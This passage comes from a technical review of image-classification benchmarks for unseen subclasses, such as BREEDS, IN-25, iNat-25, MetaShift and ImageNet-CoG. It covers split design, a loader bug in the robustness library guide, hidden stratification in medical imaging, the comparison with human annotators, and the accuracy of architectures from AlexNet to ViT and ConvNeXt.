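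The procedure also requires no new images or labels. Santurkar and colleagues point out that it would work for other datasets whose classes form groups, such as CIFAR-100 and Open Images. If a dataset has no hierarchy, someone can group its classes by hand, and the effort depends on the number of classes, not the number of images. Santurkar and colleagues also suggest dividing other kinds of data by a recorded attribute, such as product reviews by brand or driving videos by location.

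### One split out of many

Santurkar and colleagues expected the source and target domains to be about equally difficult because subclasses are assigned to them at random. This is true on average, but a single draw can be lopsided. In Entity-13, nine of the 20 subclasses of "mammal" are dog breeds. Three are in the source domain, along with animals as varied as a tiger, a hippopotamus and a dugong, and the other six are in the target domain. A model trained on the source domain has therefore already seen some dogs when it has to recognise the other breeds. If the domains were swapped, a model trained mostly on dogs would have to recognise the hippopotamus and the dugong, which is probably harder. This imbalance is not unusual, since a random split of these 20 subclasses would divide the dogs at least this unevenly 37% of the time.

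Even with the same 68 subclasses, Living-17 has six possible splits for each superclass, and so 6^17, or about 17 trillion, for the whole task. Most papers use only the published split. For example, *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022), a study of how models adapt to new domains, generated Living-17 and Entity-30 with the functions in the robustness library. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) used the same two tasks, along with several variants of ImageNet, to test models trained on only a few images.

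A fixed split makes results from different papers easier to compare, but it also hides a source of uncertainty. The usual formula for a proportion, applied to the ResNet-50's target accuracy on Living-17, gives almost the same confidence interval as the published ±2.42 points:

1.96 × √(0.582 × 0.418 / 1,700) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The published interval therefore covers little more than the random variation from having 1,700 test images. It does not measure how much the accuracy would change with other subclasses, and the comparison of good and bad splits suggests it could change a lot. If one training method beats another by three points on the published split, the advantage might disappear on a different one. Researchers could check by averaging over several random splits, but they would have to train a new model for each. This would take a lot of compute, since Santurkar and colleagues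 trained every Living-17 model for 450 epochs, or passes through the training data.

Papers that report results on the same task do not always use the same test set. *RLSbench* (2023), a benchmark for domain adaptation, makes four domains from each BREEDS task, trains on one and tests on the other three. It re-splits each domain's images, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (2023) has only one source and one target domain per task but uses the same 80/20 split. For Living-17, a fifth of 44,200 images is 8,840, about five times as many as in the standard test set. At an accuracy of 58%, this would narrow the confidence interval to about ±1 point. But because the test images are different, small differences from earlier results may not be meaningful.

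A change in the subclasses matters more. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) describes an Entity-30 task with 159,037 source training images, of which the largest superclass has 4.9% and the smallest 1.58%. These figures cannot come from the published split, which gives each superclass four source subclasses of at most 1,300 images, or 5,200 in total. The largest superclass has about 7,800 images, which requires six subclasses, and the smallest has about 2,500, or roughly two subclasses. The study's split for "fruit" is identical to the published one, so a reader who checked only that example would not notice the difference.

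The same study then adds some labelled target images to the source data. This suits its purpose of adjusting a model to a new mixture of data, but the held-out subclasses are no longer unseen. The shift becomes a change in subclass proportions, and the resulting accuracy is weak evidence of how a model would perform on subclasses it has never encountered. A paper that reports results on "Entity-30" should therefore state which subclasses are in each domain and which images it tested on.

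### Why scores differ between tasks

The four tasks do not get steadily easier as their superclasses get narrower. Santurkar and colleagues say that broad superclasses should make a benchmark more challenging because their subclasses vary more, but their ResNet-50 did better on Entity-13, which has the broadest superclasses, than on Entity-30. Its target accuracy was 62.5% on Entity-13 and 51.2% on Entity-30, and the accuracy gaps were 29.1 and 38.1 points.

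This doesn't show that broad categories are easier, because several other things change along with their breadth:

- Entity-13 has 13 possible answers and Entity-30 has 30, so random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time on one and 3.3% on the other.
- A model learns each superclass from ten subclasses in Entity-13 but only four in Entity-30. With more subclasses in training, it is more likely that one of them resembles a held-out subclass.
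- Each superclass has up to 13,000 training images in Entity-13 and up to 5,200 in Entity-30.

Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of broader categories, and two tasks are not enough to separate them.

Living-17 and Non-living-26 are a better pair to compare. Both take their superclasses from level 5 and use two training subclasses per superclass. The ResNet-50 had a target accuracy of 58.2% on Living-17 and 41.8% on Non-living-26. But Non-living-26 has nine more superclasses to choose from, and its class lists include doubtful cases such as the parking meter under "timepiece". The 16-point difference is therefore weak evidence that models generalise better across animals than across objects.

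Training time also differs. Santurkar and colleagues trained for 300 epochs on the two Entity tasks and 450 on the other two. Entity-13 has up to 169,000 images per epoch, so a model trained on it processes up to 51 million images, counting repeats. A model trained on Living-17 processes about 20 million, despite the longer schedule.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. When Santurkar and colleagues compared models with people, they scored each image against only two superclasses at a time, which makes the chance level 50% on every task. This corrects for the number of possible answers at test time, but the models were still trained on different amounts of data. To isolate the effect of breadth, a designer would need new tasks from different levels with the same number of superclasses, training subclasses and images. Changing `level` also changes the number of superclasses, and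 lowering `Nsubclasses` to match another task can admit superclasses that were previously too small. The designer would therefore have to choose a fixed number of superclasses from those that qualify at each level, and repeat the experiment with several random choices.

Until someone does this, the safest comparisons are between models on the same task and split. Improving target accuracy on all four tasks is stronger evidence for a method than improving it on one. But averaging the four raw scores, or ranking the tasks by them, mixes the difficulty of the shift with the size of the task.

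### Errors in the published instructions

The online guide to the robustness library contains a mistake that would invalidate the whole test. After creating a dataset for each domain, the example code builds the loader for the target images, the object that supplies them to the model, from the source dataset. The line and its correction are:

```
# as printed
loaders_target = dataset_source.make_loaders(num_workers, batch_size)

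# corrected
loaders_target = dataset_target.make_loaders(num_workers, batch_size)
```

With the printed line, "target accuracy" is source accuracy measured a second time. On Living-17, the ResNet-50 would appear to score about 92% on unseen subclasses instead of 58%, and the accuracy gap would vanish. The latest version of the robustness guide has the same mistake. An accuracy gap close to zero is a warning sign. For a quick check, readers can run the guide's code for displaying sample images. If the row titled "Target" shows sloth bears and no polar bears, the loader is wrong.

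Two smaller traps concern the split. The guide introduces one example as a "less adversarial" partition, but the code uses "rand", and getting the easier split requires changing the setting to "good". The pseudocode in the BREEDS paper numbers the sampled subclasses and assigns those numbered up to half of `Nsub` to the source domain. This gives equal halves only if the numbering starts at one. Python's `enumerate` function, which the pseudocode resembles, starts at zero by default, so a literal translation would put three of the four bears in the source domain and leave one for the test.

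## Other benchmark designs for hidden, rare and unseen subclasses

Two years before BREEDS, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, tested "subtype robustness", a classifier's ability to put unfamiliar subclasses into the right superclass. Other researchers have since built larger versions of these tests, and some have also studied related problems, such as subclasses that are rare in the training data or familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

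### The first subtype robustness tests

The simplest of these tests uses CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small images in 20 superclasses of five subclasses each. Hendrycks and Dietterich held out one, two, three or four subclasses from every superclass and trained a network on the rest. On average across the four settings, the network misclassified 59.7% of images from held-out subclasses and 13.2% of images from known ones. Random guessing would misclassify 95% of images, so some of what the network learned carried over to the held-out subclasses.

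That average covers very different conditions. The network learns each superclass from four subclasses and 2,000 training images when one subclass is held out, but from one subclass and 500 images when four are held out. A higher error with four held out could come from less variety or from less data. Su and colleagues later separated these two effects on a larger dataset by varying the number of training subclasses from one to four while keeping the number of images per superclass fixed.

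Another of the 2018 tests used 10,000 icons from companies such as Apple and Google, in 50 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich held out 50 subclasses, such as the duck icons in "bird", and three networks classified between 57.5% and 60.0% of the held-out icons correctly. The same three types of network scored at least 97.2% when the test icons were only alternative versions of icons in the training set. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from this second result that the networks had enough training data, but it is a rather weak check, since successive versions of an icon may be nearly identical.

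The third test influenced later work the most. It uses 25 broad classes, including "bear", "beverage" and "musical instrument", that Hendrycks and Dietterich picked by hand from the full ImageNet collection. A subclass counts as seen if it is in the 1,000-class set and as unseen if it is only in the full collection. The test could therefore reuse the many existing networks trained on the 1,000 classes, since none of them had trained on the unseen subclasses. Each network needed only a new last layer, trained on the seen subclasses to predict the 25 broad classes.

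The revised version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), plots the results without giving exact figures. The networks were noticeably less accurate on unseen subclasses, and the architectures all stayed close to a single trend line.

Classes in the full collection overlap, so the rule can wrongly count a subclass as unseen. "Hound" counts as unseen because it is not one of the 1,000 classes, but its photographs may show beagles, which the networks have trained on. The contest organisers also chose the 1,000 classes for their own purposes, not at random, so seen and unseen subclasses may differ in ways other than novelty.

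### IN-25 and iNat-25

Su and colleagues developed the third test into a benchmark called IN-25. It has the same 25 superclasses, with 383 seen and 3,872 unseen subclasses. The main change is that they trained each network from scratch on about 489,000 images labelled only with their superclass, as Santurkar and colleagues had done for BREEDS.

The number of seen subclasses per superclass ranges from 117 for "dog" to one for "fungus". Su and colleagues kept this imbalance in the training data but gave every superclass equal weight in the test. The test set for unseen subclasses has 7,500 images, or 300 per superclass. This averages fewer than two images per subclass, compared with 50 in BREEDS. IN-25 therefore covers far more unseen subclasses than Living-17 but can't reliably measure accuracy on any particular one.

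For iNat-25, Su and colleagues used photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife sightings. The 2021 iNaturalist dataset has 2.7 million images of 10,000 species. The superclasses are the 25 orders (broad biological groups such as beetles or owls) with more than 100 species each. The species in each order are split evenly between the source and target domains, so each domain has 3,427 species. Each species has 50 training images and 10 test images, for a total of about 171,000 training and 34,000 test images per domain.

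A biological taxonomy settles several questions that the BREEDS designers had to answer by judgement. Each species belongs to one genus, each genus to one family and each family to one order, so no species can fall under two superclasses. The taxonomy also avoids questionable groupings such as Entity-30's listing of knee pads as footwear. The test matches a real task, because a classifier for monitoring wildlife will have to handle species that its developers had no photographs of.

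Taxonomic rank also provides a measure of distance that doesn't depend on any network. For example, a coyote is close to training data that contains grey wolves, which share its genus. It is further from red foxes, which share only its family, and further still from brown bears, which share only its order, Carnivora. Su and colleagues suggest using rank to control how severe the shift is, but they report only overall results for iNat-25.

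Their split probably holds out few species that are only distantly related to those in the training data. If a genus has n species in the dataset and each has an even chance of going to either side, the probability that a held-out species has no member of its genus in the training data is (1/2)^(n − 1), or about 6% for a genus of five. A harder test could hold out whole genera or families, much like the "bad" splits in BREEDS.

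Several things remain confounded even with a sound taxonomy:

- Shared descent does not guarantee a similar appearance. A caterpillar looks less like the adult butterfly of its own species than many butterflies look like one another.
- Ranks are not equivalent across groups. Two fungi in one genus may differ more, or less, than two birds in one genus.
- Species live in different places, so a new species often comes with new vegetation, light and terrain.

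iNat-25 also has far more training subclasses per superclass than BREEDS. Its orders average 137 training species each, while a superclass in Living-17 has two training subclasses. Su and colleagues found a smaller accuracy gap on iNat-25 than on their ImageNet tasks, which may have more to do with this coverage than with the taxonomy.

### Hidden stratification

To hold out a subclass, a designer needs to know which images belong to it, but medical datasets often contain subclasses that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers both solid and subsolid tumours. A model may detect one kind much better than the other, and a combined score will hide the difference.

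One of their cases concerns pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. When a radiologist reviewed its mistakes, many of the cases it had missed turned out to have no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had one, which made it possible to score the two groups separately:

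| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the network detects. Four in five pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

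The model had probably learned to rely on drains, but this may not explain the whole difference. Untreated pneumothoraces can be small enough for radiologists to miss, so they may also be harder to detect. This example is closer to the spurious correlation in Waterbirds than to the new subclasses in BREEDS, because a chest drain is not a kind of pneumothorax in the way that a Dalmatian is a kind of dog.

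A network can also perform poorly on a subclass just because that subclass is rare in the training data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphin images from the CIFAR-100 training data. The network's accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while its accuracy on the whole superclass of aquatic mammals fell only from 69% to 65%. Dolphins make up a fifth of that superclass, so a 14-point loss on dolphins lowers the average by 2.8 points. Incorrect labels had a similar effect. When the researchers randomly assigned a quarter of the mountain images to a wrong superclass, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by 5 points on their superclass.

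A model with high overall accuracy can still be less accurate on a rare subclass. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of those that a radiologist classed as subtle. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure corresponds to about four missed cases. Even complete failure on this subclass would have lowered overall sensitivity by less than six percentage points.

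Finding hidden subclasses is difficult. Experts can label the test set in more detail, but only with subclasses they think of. They can also look for patterns in a model's mistakes, as the radiologist did, but a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes for anyone to notice. Software can group images by the features a network computes. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few errors. The same method did not separate the known subclasses in X-rays of bones and joints.

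*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports that models trained only on superclass labels often perform very unevenly across subclasses. It proposes GEORGE, a method meant to measure and reduce this unevenness when subclass labels are unknown.

When researchers compare groups, the result depends on how they define them. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of mammograms, accounts for overlap between categories such as age, race and breast density. After adjusting for all three, the researchers still found that networks were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. They could have overlooked this if they had compared patients by age or race alone. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise warns that the patient information developers can most easily get does not always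 match the groups a model fails on.

### Familiar objects in new surroundings

BREEDS changes the subclass, and the background often changes with it. Liang and Zou (2022), in *MetaShift*, changed the surroundings instead. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of more than 100,000 photographs in which annotators had labelled the objects, and divided each class by context. The result is 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes, with names such as "cat with sink" or "dog with surfboard". For each class, the method has four steps:

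1. Form a set of images for every tag that occurs with the class, and discard sets that are too small, for example those with fewer than 25 images.
2. Measure how much each pair of sets X and Y overlaps, using |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|). If 50 cat photographs contain a sink, 80 contain a faucet and 30 contain both, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6.
3. Connect the sets in a graph, with the overlap as the strength of each link, and remove weak links, such as those below 0.1.
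4. Give each set coordinates that place strongly linked sets close together. The distance between two sets is then a measure of the shift between them.

The last step lets a researcher vary the size of the shift. Liang and Zou made four tasks with two classes each. In every task they kept the test images fixed and replaced the training images of one class with images from increasingly distant contexts. The table shows the accuracy of standard training for the nearest and farthest contexts:

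| Task | Test images | Nearest context: distance | Accuracy | Farthest context: distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Dogs with shelves | 0.44 | 84.4% | 1.43 | 24.0% |
| Bus or truck | Trucks with aeroplanes | 0.81 | 95.0% | 1.52 | 60.9% |
| Elephant or horse | Horses with barns | 0.44 | 96.4% | 1.44 | 72.9% |
| Bowl or cup | Cups with coffee | 0.16 | 88.8% | 1.31 | 27.6% |

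Accuracy falls with distance in every task, but difficulty can vary at the same distance. At a distance of about 1.4, the network recognised 72.9% of the horses but only 24.0% of the dogs.

Accuracy on dogs is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so unfamiliar surroundings can't be the only cause. In that version of the task, the training cats are on sofas and beds, while the training dogs are with boats and surfboards. The network could separate them by learning that indoor animals are cats, and would then misclassify a dog beside a shelf as a cat. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of distance between contexts from that of a misleading link between context and class.

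MetaShift can also change the proportions of contexts without removing any. In another cat-and-dog task, most training cats are indoors and most training dogs are outdoors. Liang and Zou reduced outdoor cats and indoor dogs from 12% of the 1,700 training images to 1%, or 17 images. On a balanced test set, standard training's average accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9%, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% to 56.2%.

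The NICO dataset has 190 sets of images across 19 classes. Its creators collected them by searching the web for phrases that describe objects in different contexts. Its larger successor, NICO++, repeats contexts such as grass, water and dim light across classes. For their benchmark, Yang and colleagues removed the rarest pairings of class and context from the NICO++ training data. A model might then have to recognise an animal in water when its training images showed that animal only on land, though they showed other animals in water.

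These datasets do not fully isolate the effect of the background. The dogs people photograph with surfboards may be different breeds from those they photograph beside shelves, and MetaShift's labels do not record breed. BREEDS has the reverse problem, since a new subclass such as polar bears often comes with a new background such as snow. Separating the two effects would require labels for both subclass and context, and enough photographs of each combination.

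### Distance from known concepts

ImageNet-CoG ranks new classes by how much their meanings differ from those of the classes a network was trained on. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues describe in *Supplementary material for Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* how they selected the new classes from the full ImageNet collection. They removed the 1,000 standard classes, every class with fewer than 782 images, all classes of people and every class that is a parent of another, such as "hound". The minimum number of images makes the new classes more comparable to the standard ones. They then removed another 70 ambiguous or potentially offensive classes by hand, which left 5,146.

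They ranked these classes by Lin similarity to the 1,000 standard ones. For two concepts c₁ and c₂ whose most specific common ancestor is c₀, the formula is:

similarity = 2 log p(c₀) / [log p(c₁) + log p(c₂)]

Here p(c) is the probability of encountering a concept in the hierarchy, which rises to 1 at the root. In an invented example, p is 0.001 for each narrow class, 0.01 for "dog" and 0.2 for "animal". Two dog breeds then have a similarity of 0.67, and a dog breed and an octopus species, whose closest common ancestor is "animal", have a similarity of 0.23. Unlike a count of steps in the tree, this measure accounts for how broad the shared ancestor is.

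From the ranked list, Sariyildiz and colleagues made five levels of 1,000 classes each, from most to least similar. They tested 31 pretrained networks by freezing their features and training a new linear classifier on labelled images from each level to predict the exact class. A good score means the features are useful for learning new classes. It doesn't show whether the network would classify an unlabelled Dalmatian as a "dog". In the terms used for BREEDS, the new classes are not unseen subclasses, because the classifier trains on their labels.

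Sariyildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned an entire ResNet-50 on each level to check whether the more distant levels simply contained harder classes. The frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance increased, which is good evidence that distance itself matters. The choice of distance measure also matters, because the distant levels were less challenging when the researchers sorted the same 5,000 classes by the similarity of their written descriptions.

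However, concepts that are supposed to be unfamiliar can appear in standard ImageNet images under other labels. Snow is one such concept at the most distant level, but it is visible in an ImageNet photograph of a Dalmatian, which a classifier for that level labelled "snow". Sariyildiz and colleagues think such cases are too few to affect their findings much.

### Comparison of the designs

| Design | What it varies | What it controls | What it cannot show |
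|---|---|---|---|
| BREEDS | Subclasses within each superclass | Source of the images; number of subclasses per domain | Whether an error comes from the new subclass or its usual background |
| CIFAR-100 subtype test | Number of held-out subclasses, from one to four | Source and size of the images | The effect of variety separately from the amount of training data |
| ImageNet-22K test and IN-25 | Subclasses outside the 1,000-class set | The 25 broad classes; in IN-25, also the weight of each superclass in the score | Accuracy on a single subclass in IN-25; the effect of novelty separately from other differences between the two sets of classes |
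| iNat-25 | Species within each order | Biological definition of the superclasses; images per species | Whether an error comes from the species' appearance or its habitat |
| Hidden stratification tests | The subclass on which researchers score a model | The model and its superclass labels | Failures on subclasses that nobody has identified or that are missing from the data |
| MetaShift | Surroundings, or their proportions | The named class; measured distance between contexts | The effect of new breeds or types of object |
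| NICO++ | Pairings of class and context | A shared list of contexts across classes | The effect of new breeds or types of object |
| ImageNet-CoG | Distance in meaning from known classes | The pretrained features; number of classes per level | Whether a model puts an unlabelled new subclass into the right superclass |

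## How people and standard models perform on unseen subclasses

Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Living-17, and it misclassified 42% of the images from held-out subclasses. This may be because the network generalises badly or because the held-out images don't visibly belong with the groups it learned. To find out, the researchers gave people a simpler version of the task.

### The human study

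The annotators were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, an annotator saw two unnamed groups of 20 photographs from the source domain, each group from a different superclass, and assigned 12 new photographs to the two groups. For example, if one group contained sloth bears and American black bears and the other contained parrots, a photograph of a polar bear would belong with the bears. Each superclass was paired with three others, and three annotators did each task.

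Santurkar and colleagues withheld the names so that annotators would judge by what the photographs showed. They ran the study with new photographs from the source domain as well, to measure how well people do without shift. They also ran it with the superclasses that Huh and colleagues had derived automatically from WordNet.

People did well on source images and only slightly worse on target images. The 2020 preprint noted that the drop was within the confidence interval on two of the four tasks, but the published version omits this. People were also more accurate with the BREEDS superclasses than with the WordNet ones, even on source images. This is good evidence that the manual edits improved the hierarchy, because the annotators had the same general knowledge when using both sets of superclasses. Part of the difference may come from the overlap between WordNet superclasses such as "covering"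 and "commodity".

Santurkar and colleagues compared people with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network and the most accurate of their standard models. They scored it on pairs of superclasses so that, like people, it had only two possible answers. The network was clearly more accurate than people on source images but less accurate on target images.

### Limits of the comparison with people

A two-way test is much easier than the full benchmark. Suppose a model always ranks the correct superclass second out of 17. Its accuracy on Living-17 would be zero, but it would beat 15 of the 16 possible rivals and score 94% on random pairs. Similarly, a model with 58.2% accuracy on the full task could score as high as 97.4% on pairs, if each of its errors involved only one rival:

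1 − (1 − 0.582)/16 ≈ 0.974

DenseNet-121 did worse than people even in this easier format, which makes the result more striking. But the study didn't test people on all 17 superclasses, so there is no human score to compare with the 58.2%. People would probably do well, since most of the animals are familiar. The study may also have skipped some of the hardest pairs. If the three alternatives to "dog" were chosen at random from the other 16 superclasses, the chance that they included "wolf" was only 3 in 16.

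The two-way format also hides doubtful class assignments. In Entity-30, the held-out images for "footwear" include knee pads. An annotator who must group a knee pad with either shoes or fruit will choose shoes, even if they don't consider it footwear. High human accuracy therefore shows only that an image fits its own group better than a rival one, and the full benchmark relies on a stronger assumption.

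The annotators also had far more prior knowledge than the network. Anyone who sees 20 photographs of bears will think "bear", whether or not the group has a name, and will already know that polar bears are bears. Polar bears are therefore an unseen subclass only for the network. The study shows that people can apply a concept they already have to the held-out images, but it doesn't show that they could learn "bear" from two dark-furred species and extend it to a white one.

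Hendrycks and Dietterich make the stronger claim that people can see a bird species for the first time and still know that it is a bird. This is surely true, though they offer it as a common observation, not an experimental result. But most people have seen dozens of other bird species by then, whereas a model trained on Living-17 learns each superclass from two subclasses. For a fairer comparison, researchers could choose categories that the annotators don't know, such as families of beetles or invented creatures, and train both people and networks on the same examples.

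Even so, the study served its main purpose, which was to check whether people can recognise the same categories in the source and target domains. They can, so the networks' failures can't be due to images that are impossible to classify.

### Standard models in 2020

Santurkar and colleagues trained several types of network from random weights on the source domain of each task, with no special robustness method. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with gaps calculated before rounding.

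| Task | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 0.68 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 0.57 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 0.63 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 0.47 |

The four classifiers' accuracies on new images of the training subclasses are within about 4 points of each other, but their accuracies on unseen subclasses differ by as much as 21 points. A developer who tested only on the training subclasses would think the classifiers were about equally good. On Non-living-26, the error rate rises from 12% on the training subclasses to 58% on unseen ones.

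The larger network had little advantage over a smaller one. On Entity-13, ResNet-18 was within about one point of ResNet-50 in both domains.

Santurkar and colleagues also trained networks on the target domain to check whether the held-out subclasses were harder to recognise than the training ones. These networks did much better on target images than networks trained on the source domain, so the held-out subclasses are learnable. The source-trained networks had trouble with them because they had learned the superclasses from other subclasses.

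### Why more accurate models keep more of their accuracy

Santurkar and colleagues compared their models with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, to show how relative accuracy rises with source accuracy. Most of the newer networks kept a larger fraction of their source accuracy on unseen subclasses than AlexNet did.

The higher relative accuracy (target accuracy divided by source accuracy) of better classifiers may partly reflect how percentages behave near 100%, rather than greater robustness. Suppose an improvement in the network raises source accuracy from 80% to 90%. The odds of a correct answer rise from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the gain for new subclasses is half as large on the logit scale, their odds rise by the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. A target accuracy of 50% then becomes 60%, and relative accuracy rises from 0.63 to 0.67,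 even though the improvement helped less with new subclasses than with familiar ones.

The increase in relative accuracy still benefits anyone who uses the classifier, because target accuracy also rose. But it doesn't mean that better networks have a special solution to subpopulation shift.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that more accurate models generally do better under shift on some benchmarks, but that this pattern fails for large groups of related images within them. Similarly, a network's average accuracy on a BREEDS task could rise because it improves on new kinds of dog and bird, even as it gets worse on new kinds of bear.

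### Five architectures in 2026

Su and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 on a wider range of datasets with five architectures: AlexNet, two ResNets, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022. They trained each from scratch on superclass labels. For CIFAR-100 they used only the two smallest networks, with three training subclasses and two held-out subclasses per superclass. Each cell in the table shows source accuracy followed by target accuracy, in percent.

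| Network | CIFAR-100 | IN-25 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 | iNat-25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 72.0 → 37.2 | 80.7 → 51.3 | 86.8 → 53.8 | 75.7 → 39.8 | 68.6 → 61.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 90.1 → 61.4 | 84.1 → 46.5 | 75.6 → 62.8 |
| ResNet-50 | not tested | 91.0 → 60.7 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 76.2 → 63.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | not tested | 84.1 → 50.1 | 79.8 → 42.5 | 63.2 → 30.3 | 65.4 → 56.2 |
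| ConvNeXt-T | not tested | 91.3 → 61.3 | 89.4 → 57.3 | 80.9 → 42.9 | 79.5 → 69.6 |

The accuracy gaps are between 29 and 40 points on CIFAR-100, IN-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and between 7 and 13 points on iNat-25. Ten years of progress in network design, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-T, raised target accuracy on IN-25 by 10 points. But source accuracy rose by almost the same amount, so the gap stayed at about 30 points. (The networks' confidence fell much less than their accuracy on new subclasses.)

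Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between networks mean little. On Living-17, ResNet-18 beat the larger ResNet-50 by 4.6 points on the target domain. That gap is probably too large to be noise from the test images alone, but it may still depend on the random starting weights or the training settings. The result gives no reason to expect a deeper network to help with only about 40,000 training images.

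The training schedule may also matter. Su and colleagues trained for up to 90 epochs on the BREEDS tasks and set aside a tenth of the source training images to choose the best version of each model. Their Living-17 networks processed at most 3.6 million images, counting repeats, less than a fifth as many as the 2020 networks. On that task, their ResNet-50 was slightly worse than the 2020 one in both domains. On Non-living-26, it was 4.1 points worse on the source domain but 3.5 points better on the target domain. Longer training may have fitted the 2020 network more closely to the training subclasses, but this is a guess because the two studies also differed in other settings.

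The finding that more accurate models keep more of their accuracy holds up fairly well on the tasks made from ImageNet. On Living-17, AlexNet kept 62% of its source accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 68%. ResNet-18's target accuracy was 61.4%, but it would have been 55.8% if the model had kept only AlexNet's share. On iNat-25, AlexNet kept the largest share of all, at 89%. ResNet-18's source accuracy was 7.0 points higher than AlexNet's, but its target accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. More accurate models therefore tend to keep more of their accuracy only on certain benchmarks, so source accuracy can't replace a test on new subclasses.

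### Why the gap is smaller on iNat-25

ResNet-50's gap between source and target accuracy is 17.7 points smaller on iNat-25 than on IN-25, mostly because its accuracy on familiar species is low. Its source accuracy is 14.8 points lower on iNat-25, while its target accuracy is only 2.9 points higher (63.6% versus 60.7%). The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that new species are a much milder problem than new ImageNet classes.

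The gap on iNat-25 is still smaller in relative terms, since the ResNet-50 kept 83% of its source accuracy there and 67% on IN-25. The wide coverage of each order probably helps, because a new beetle will often resemble some beetle in the training set. iNat-25 seems to be hard largely because recognising 25 biological orders from photographs that vary a lot is difficult in both domains. The classifier still misidentifies the order of more than a third of new species.

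### Why the vision transformer does badly

ViT-B/16 has the lowest target accuracy of the five networks on every dataset where Su and colleagues tested it, probably because it had too few training images to make up for its lack of built-in assumptions about images.

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image. Each filter responds to a small neighbourhood of pixels, a built-in assumption called locality. Because the filters are the same everywhere, a network that learns to detect an ear in one corner can detect that ear in any other corner. This second assumption is called translation equivariance.

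A vision transformer divides an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across all the patches. ViT-B/16 uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patches. The network can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, but it has to learn from data that neighbouring patches usually belong together. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) gives this as the reason convolutional networks do better than ordinary vision transformers when both train from scratch or pretrain on limited data.

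*IBiT* (2025), which proposes a way to build such assumptions into a transformer, states that an ordinary transformer needs 14 million to 300 million images to beat convolutional networks. Su and colleagues had about 489,000 training images for IN-25 and 39,780 for Living-17, so even the lower figure is 29 times the size of the first training set and 352 times the size of the second. These thresholds are for pretraining followed by further training on another task, so they are only a rough guide here. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes the same pattern in the original transformer experiments, where a ResNet did better after pretraining on smaller datasets and the transformer overtook it as the datasets grew.

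The results in the table fit this explanation. ViT-B/16 is already weak on the source domain, where no subclass is new. On Non-living-26, its source accuracy is 17.7 points below ConvNeXt-T's. Su and colleagues trained both networks with the same optimiser, so the optimiser alone can't explain the difference.

Low source accuracy may not be the full explanation, though. On IN-25, the largest of the datasets, ViT-B/16 was 3.4 points more accurate than AlexNet on familiar subclasses but 1.2 points less accurate on new ones. The transformer seems to have learned more features that work only for the training subclasses.

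Researchers disagree about how much of this weakness is inherent in the transformer design. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) cites later work disputing the claim that transformers can't generalise from small datasets, and notes that ResNets with modern training are about as accurate as transformers. A training recipe designed for small datasets might have helped ViT-B/16 considerably. Its scores are good evidence against training an ordinary vision transformer from scratch on a few tens of thousands of images, but weak evidence about transformers trained on far more data.

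### More kinds of example with the same number of images

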